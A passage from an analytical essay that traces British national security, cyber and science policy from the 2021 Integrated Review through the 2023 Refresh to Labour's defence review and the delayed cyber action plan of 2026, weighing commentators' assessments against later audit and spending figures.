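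Even that is open to dispute. The International Institute for Strategic Studies credited Britain with "clear strategic oversight at the political level" and well-established roles for the home, defence, foreign and digital secretaries. Martin was less sure, writing in *Six security tests for the new cyber strategy* (2021) that Britain had never had, or particularly needed, a lead minister for cyber security, but perhaps now needed one. The National Security Council was increasingly setting internet policy, and the digital department had no seat there. Martin feared that a military and intelligence view of the internet would become Britain's digital policy because nobody was present to argue for its civilian uses.

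Devanny expected most of the solution to come from slower work. He wanted a better domestic supply of cyber talent and innovation, more success in recruiting and keeping experts in government, stronger security across the public and private sectors, and closer coordination with allies. Above all, he wanted the government to stay focused on security and resilience. The essay gives no costs or deadlines for any of this, although the April report proposed a Cabinet Office audit of the cyber workforce. His diagnosis was sound, as a government inquiry in 2020 had found skills shortages at every level, from basic to specialist. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, despite its praise, thought it too soon to judge the training schemes that followed.

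### Was the Review's approach better than this suggests?

Danny Steed, a research fellow at the Henry Jackson Society, a London think tank, argued in *The United Kingdom's New Vision of Cyber Power* (2021) that the Review put Britain on the "correct forward path" because ministers now treated cyber as an element of national power as well as a threat. He developed the point in the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK's Integrated Review and the future of cyber*. The National Cyber Security Centre had handled 723 incidents in its latest reporting year, and the number had risen every year. Steed concluded that resilience was necessary but not sufficient.

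His figures show that attacks kept growing despite better defences, but not that offence would stop the growth, and Martin considered offensive cyber "strikingly ineffective" as a deterrent against hostile states. Steed, however, expected diplomacy, not offence, to matter most, and thought that keeping the internet free from authoritarian control was arguably more important than resilience at home. He and Devanny do differ on this. They were close on the Force, and Steed cited Devanny and Stevens on its limited size. Like Devanny, he found no developed doctrine of cyber power in the Review.

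Conrad Prince, a senior cyber adviser at the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), took a position between them in RUSI's *What the Integrated Review Means for the UK's Cyber Strategy* (2021). He considered the five cyber themes well chosen but mostly generic, with a sense of "more of the same". He defended joint planning for the practical reason that offensive and defensive teams should not build duplicate training programmes. But he thought that offence had only a narrow role in cyber security and that the case for organising policy around "cyber power" remained unproven.

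Martin made a more basic objection, that the Review contained no new cyber policies and no new money. Shortly before publication, the government had promised in *International Policy Review Puts Cyber at the centre of the UK's Security* that the Review's commitments would "dramatically" enhance Britain's ability to deter its adversaries. By May, Martin acknowledged one new announcement, the promise of a strategy. He could have added the ministerial group, but that was an administrative change. He was right about the substance, as Johnson had announced the Force's expansion four months before the Review.

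Devanny was right to write cautiously of a "potential shift" from cyber security towards cyber power, because the shift in the Review itself was mainly one of language and emphasis. The evidence that money and people were moving towards offence came from the earlier decision to expand the Force. A lack of new money for security did not necessarily mean neglect. Martin thought security was already well funded and needed protection from cuts more than a large increase.

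The criticisms of cyber do not apply to the rest of the technology agenda. Martin called the Review's wider plan for British technology "excellent public policy" and thought it had enough funding and legal change behind it, although he doubted that ministers would follow through. He judged the resources more favourably than Devanny and Gearson did. Prince also found the technology proposals by far the most developed part of the cyber plans. For the rest, he was waiting for the strategy, which he hoped ministers would publish in time to influence the autumn spending review.

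## 2022 to 2026: the Refresh, a new government and the record of delivery

By the time the third King's volume appeared in October 2022, Kabul had fallen to the Taliban, Russia had invaded Ukraine and Johnson had left office. Briffa, Devanny and Gearson thought that through its diplomacy and material support for Ukraine, Britain was arguably acting as the "problem-solving" and "burden-sharing" country the Review had promised, one that works actively with its allies. They also thought the war had shown that British strategy must start from European issues and relationships.

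Their tone was milder than Devanny and Gearson's a year earlier. They still considered the Review an important framework, because no government could achieve its aims without companies, civil society and other states. They thought Truss should have the chance to revise the strategy and machinery of government she had inherited, as each new prime minister since 2010 had done. But the timing was poor, because Whitehall was still absorbing earlier changes such as the merger of the aid department with the Foreign Office.

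Ricketts was sharper in his own essay for the volume, repeating that the Review had set no clear priorities and arguing that the war was now determining them. He wrote that aircraft carriers were good for showing the flag in the Indo-Pacific but of little use for defending NATO allies' territory, and that the size of the army needed urgent rethinking. Julia Balm, a doctoral candidate at King's, made a similar argument about technology. Ministers had promised £1.4 billion for space over a decade, and she thought even that sum called for "ruthless prioritisation".

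The editors thought documents like the Review were useful for identifying long-term priorities, so that governments could direct money, time and energy to them, and did not blame it for failing to predict events. When announcing the volume, Briffa, Devanny and Gearson added that strategic planning has value only if someone monitors, evaluates and, where necessary, adapts it. Truss had already ordered a quick update to the Review, led by her adviser John Bew, who had also worked on the original. She wanted it by the end of 2022, but she left office first, and Sunak published it in March 2023.

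### What the Refresh changed

The UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023) concluded that the broad direction of 2021 had been right but that reaching its objectives would take more investment and a greater share of national resources. This nearly conceded Devanny and Gearson's point about money, although ministers said more was needed because the world had become more dangerous faster than they had expected.

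Science and technology had been the first of the four objectives in 2021. It now became the core of the last of four "pillars", though ministers still said that this pillar underpinned the others. They now named five priority technologies: AI, semiconductors, quantum technologies, future telecommunications and engineering biology. Three of these had been the case studies in 2021. The list is a step towards the choices that critics had wanted, but five fields is still a wide range for a country of Britain's size.

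Ministers also promised to set up a task force with industry to build British capability in foundation models, the large AI systems that developers can adapt to many tasks. They expected these models to have far-reaching effects on security and prosperity. They warned that advances in AI and other fields were making it easier to harm countries and individuals remotely, and sometimes anonymously.

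A new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would coordinate the work under a Science and Technology Framework, a plan to create the right conditions for research and industry and keep pace with competitors in the five fields. In his foreword, Sunak committed the government to spending £20 billion a year on research and development by 2024–25. He called Britain a "top five nation" in innovation, AI and cyber, whereas Johnson had wanted it to be at least third in the world for research and innovation by 2030.

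The National Security Council was to oversee a "strategic cycle", including regular monitoring and evaluation of progress. The King's editors had recommended much the same five months earlier, but such recommendations are common and there is no sign that ministers took the idea from them.

Ministers published the Refresh outside a spending review, so the old problem of sequence remained. According to RUSI's *How Refreshing?*, Truss had launched the update with a promise to spend 3% of GDP on defence by 2030, but Sunak dropped it. He instead offered £5 billion over two years and an aspiration to reach 2.5% when the economy allowed. Ian Bond (2023), in *The best national security that (no) money can buy?*, found the Refresh more sober than the original but thought the gap between Britain's challenges and its resources had grown. He also observed that the "integration" had left out the Treasury.

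Devanny comments only briefly on the Refresh, in a December 2025 article on cyber strategy. He describes it as the most recent strategic blueprint when Labour took office, but does not assess it.

### Labour's reviews of defence and security

Labour won the July 2024 election. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, began a Strategic Defence Review but decided Britain did not need a new national security strategy. He changed his mind in February 2025 and commissioned a quick one, timed to appear with the defence review before that June's NATO summit. In *The U.K.'s Cybersecurity Refresh*, Devanny (2025) recalls that the initial decision not to write a new strategy "raised eyebrows", because a government would normally settle its wider priorities before planning its armed forces.

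Devanny (2020) had set out that sequence in *The year ahead*, well before the Integrated Review appeared. He wanted a single coherent view to guide spending, policy and operations, and a strategic review aligned as closely as possible with the spending review. He also wanted officials to start with an honest account of what had and had not worked since 2010, and thought they could finish in six months. Labour brought its documents close together, but it began planning for defence seven months before it commissioned the strategy that should have guided that planning.

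Devanny assessed the result in RUSI's *Cyber and the Strategic Defence Review*, published in June 2025. In evidence to the reviewers, he had asked them to consider the lessons of setting up and running the National Cyber Force, make the armed forces' work on cyber more coherent, and reflect on how well "responsible, democratic cyber power" had served as a public message. The reviewers concentrated on the second request. They proposed a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to coordinate scattered teams and simplify how the armed forces assign tasks to the National Cyber Force. The new command would not carry out offensive operations itself.

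Devanny considered this "entirely sensible" but thought it left open how best to use the Force, the question he had raised in 2021. He was only slightly disappointed, because the Force belongs partly to the intelligence agencies and a review confined to defence could not have settled the matter. He also defended the reviewers against complaints about vague spending plans, saying that such plans were a matter for ministers. His only remark on AI was that the reviewers had alluded to its further use in cyber operations without treating the subject systematically.

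Danny Steed had been more favourable than Devanny to the Integrated Review's approach to cyber, but in the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK Strategic Defence Review (SDR), cyber and British warfare*, he called Devanny's disappointment justified, if understated. Steed had warned in early 2021 of a "conceptual black hole" around the Force's role and thought it was still there. He also reported the argument that the government had undermined its defence plans a week after the SDR with a spending review that put health first.

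### What Devanny wanted from the next cyber strategy

The December 2025 article, published by the American national security website Lawfare, is Devanny's fullest account of how British cyber strategy developed. He wrote it while the government was preparing a successor to the 2022 National Cyber Strategy. He says that in the 2022 strategy ministers dropped the word "security" from the title, presented cyber more openly as a contest between states, and particularly emphasised the strategic importance of emerging technologies. He thinks it was arguably the high point for the phrase "responsible, democratic cyber power" in British strategy. But ministers also conceded in it that their approach to deterrence did not seem to have fundamentally changed attackers' calculations.

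Devanny therefore asked whether deterrence was the right aim for every kind of cyber threat. He wanted more emphasis on resilience, particularly in critical infrastructure, but not at the expense of everything else. He also argued that the government should explain how it would use the National Cyber Force for strategic advantage, keep the ability to punish attackers, and do more to disrupt their operations continuously. He and his co-authors had recommended similar persistent, low-level action in April 2021.

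He identified two political problems that recur in every cyber strategy. The government never has enough money for everything it wants to do, so it has to choose. Building skills and secure systems also takes longer than an electoral cycle, while ministers want results they can announce before the next election. He suggested planning some early successes, but did not claim that this would keep later ministers committed. None of the main parties had a distinctive view of cyber strategy, so he expected little change of direction, which suggests that the risk is neglect more than reversal.

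Devanny thinks Labour could have avoided this by spending its years up to 2029 carrying out existing commitments and passing long-delayed legislation. Instead, after giving cyber relatively little attention, it announced in May 2025 that it would write a new strategy.

#### The aid cut, again

Devanny also questioned Labour's decision to fund a modest increase in military spending by cutting the aid budget by 40%. He asked whether officials had first assessed the effect on national security as a whole, or whether ministers had simply needed the money. The answer matters for cyber policy because Britain helps other countries improve their cyber defences and negotiates with them over rules for cyberspace. He urged parliamentary committees to examine the consequences.

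He and Philip Berry had raised much the same question about the smaller cut Sunak made as Chancellor. They had also forecast, based on a historical pattern, that Labour would pledge to restore a separate aid department. Starmer did not follow that pattern and kept the combined department once in office. In his 2025 proposals, Devanny assumes that it will continue.

#### Several documents instead of one

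Devanny's main practical proposal was to replace the single national cyber strategy with several shorter documents for different readers. The Foreign Office could write an international strategy, the Home Office one on cybercrime, and the science department one on resilience at home. He credited Conrad Prince with the point that a company checking what the government requires of it should not have to read about Britain's vision of itself as a cyber power.

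The proposal is slightly at odds with Devanny's 2021 call for clearer ownership of cyber, because three departments writing three documents would need someone at the centre of government to settle their disagreements. He expected coordination to continue inside government whatever ministers published, but did not return to his earlier idea of a deputy national security adviser for cyber.

Devanny mentions AI once in the article, in a bracketed sentence about recruitment for offensive cyber. He wrote that it could affect future staffing plans, citing a report by the AI company Anthropic on attackers who had misused its systems to conduct autonomous cyberattacks. If software can do part of the work, his earlier doubt about how much 3,000 people could achieve may need revising, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

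### The missed target for government systems

Devanny thought the largest problem was a shortage of resources for the existing strategy, not necessarily the lack of a new one. He cited as evidence a recent audit, almost certainly the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). Ministers had promised in 2022 to have the government's critical functions "significantly hardened to cyberattack by 2025". The auditors found that ministers would miss this target, as Sam Trendall reported in *Government must address cyber security staffing shortage, NAO warns* (2025).

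Independent assessors examined 58 critical government IT systems in 2024 and found significant gaps in their resilience, according to the National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly*. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated "legacy" systems, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were. One in three cyber security posts in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24, and the National Audit Office found that more than half were vacant in several departments. The National Cyber Security Centre managed 430 incidents in the year to August 2024 and judged 89 of them nationally significant.

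Devanny wrote in December that the audit showed the government had missed its target. The auditors had reported in January that the government was going to miss it, using figures then up to a year old, but departments could hardly have closed gaps of that size in the time left. The vacancies support his 2021 warning that the government needed to get better at recruiting and keeping experts. They do not show where the missing specialists were working, so they do not confirm his other fear, that the National Cyber Force would take the best people from cyber security.

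### Research spending and the superpower goal

Research funding went better. Organisations in Britain carried out £79.4 billion of research and development in 2024, or 2.71% of GDP, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026). That was already above the 2.4% target for 2027. The government's own net spending rose by 11.6% to £20.4 billion in the financial year 2024–25, according to the Office's *Research and development expenditure by the UK government* (2026), so it appears to meet Sunak's £20 billion promise, although the promise may have counted spending differently.

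These results are evidence against calling the research budget "unrealistic", but much weaker evidence that the Integrated Review caused the spending. R&D spending had stayed at about 2.7% of GDP for three years, according to the National Centre for Universities and Business' *UK R&D spending rises to £79.4bn in 2024 but recovery remains fragile*. Britain was therefore already above the target in 2022, before most of the new programmes could have had much effect.

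The same figures put Britain in line with the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and fourth in the G7 behind Japan, the United States and Germany. Britain therefore cannot be third in the world on this measure, which supports Neville-Jones's doubts about the target. But Johnson's deadline was 2030, and he also had in mind measures of research and innovation other than spending.

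*Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader in science* (July 2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, argued that Britain had plenty of ambition and that its main weakness was instead a lack of sustained focus. Governments had published many strategies but changed their priorities with each new leader or reshuffle, and replaced funding programmes before they could build lasting capability. Companies that began in Britain still often had to look abroad for capital to grow, a problem ministers had acknowledged in 2021.

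Chatham House's one favourable example was the 2023 national quantum strategy. It praised the government for identifying where Britain had an advantage, setting measurable objectives and considering the economy and national security together. It wanted the same approach for AI, engineering biology, semiconductors, communications and advanced materials. Chatham House's diagnosis is close to Devanny's second recurring problem, the mismatch between long-term work and short political timetables. They differ in emphasis on his first problem, scarce money. Devanny starts from the shortage, whereas Chatham House accepts that Britain will never match American or Chinese spending and asks it to concentrate what it has. Chatham House's explanation fits the record on research better, because the money for research largely arrived.

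### AI, cyber and science policy in late 2026

Chatham House advised the next prime minister to set up a technology forecasting team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Two weeks later Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer, broke up the department, which was little more than three years old. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, while telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models, moved to the Cabinet Office. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government and a post of prime ministerial adviser on AI.

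Ministers argued that technology should not be treated as a separate sector with its own department, because it underpins every industry and public service. James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology as scattered across government and reported that experts were divided. The change creates, at least for AI, the kind of central ownership that Devanny had wanted for cyber in 2021, but it also removes the department that he had suggested, seven months before, should lead on domestic cyber resilience.

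Some of the better evidence of delivery also comes from AI, though Devanny cited none of it in his 2025 articles. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that two pilot projects using advanced AI had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and that the AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. The figure comes from the government and does not show how serious the flaws were. Still, the pilots address the weakness the auditors had found, using a technology that ministers had made a priority.

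That month's budget gave the Institute £120 million over four years, according to Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*. It also provided £70 million for a centre at the National Cyber Security Centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities, and £60 million for the first phase of "Cyber Shield", a system of AI agents meant to find and repair weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure networks.

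By late November 2026, the government had still not published the cyber strategy that Devanny had been expecting. Ministers had intended to release it by the end of 2025. They then renamed it the National Cyber Action Plan and were close to publishing it in July when Starmer resigned. Officials missed another date in mid-November and were aiming for 9 December. A cabinet reshuffle in September 2025 also delayed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the core of which civil servants had completed in 2022. Devanny had expected the bill's provisions to take effect in 2027 at the earliest, and the expected enforcement date has since slipped to 2028.

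Officials told Alexander Martin that substantial work had been done despite the delays, and the budget partly supports that claim. A House of Lords committee, however, warned that the government "appears complacent" about potentially catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks. The delays are good evidence for Devanny's point about political timetables, since a reshuffle and a resignation held up work on which the parties barely disagreed. People familiar with the plan expected it to have three sections, on threat, growth and resilience, and said the critical details would be in its implementation schedule.
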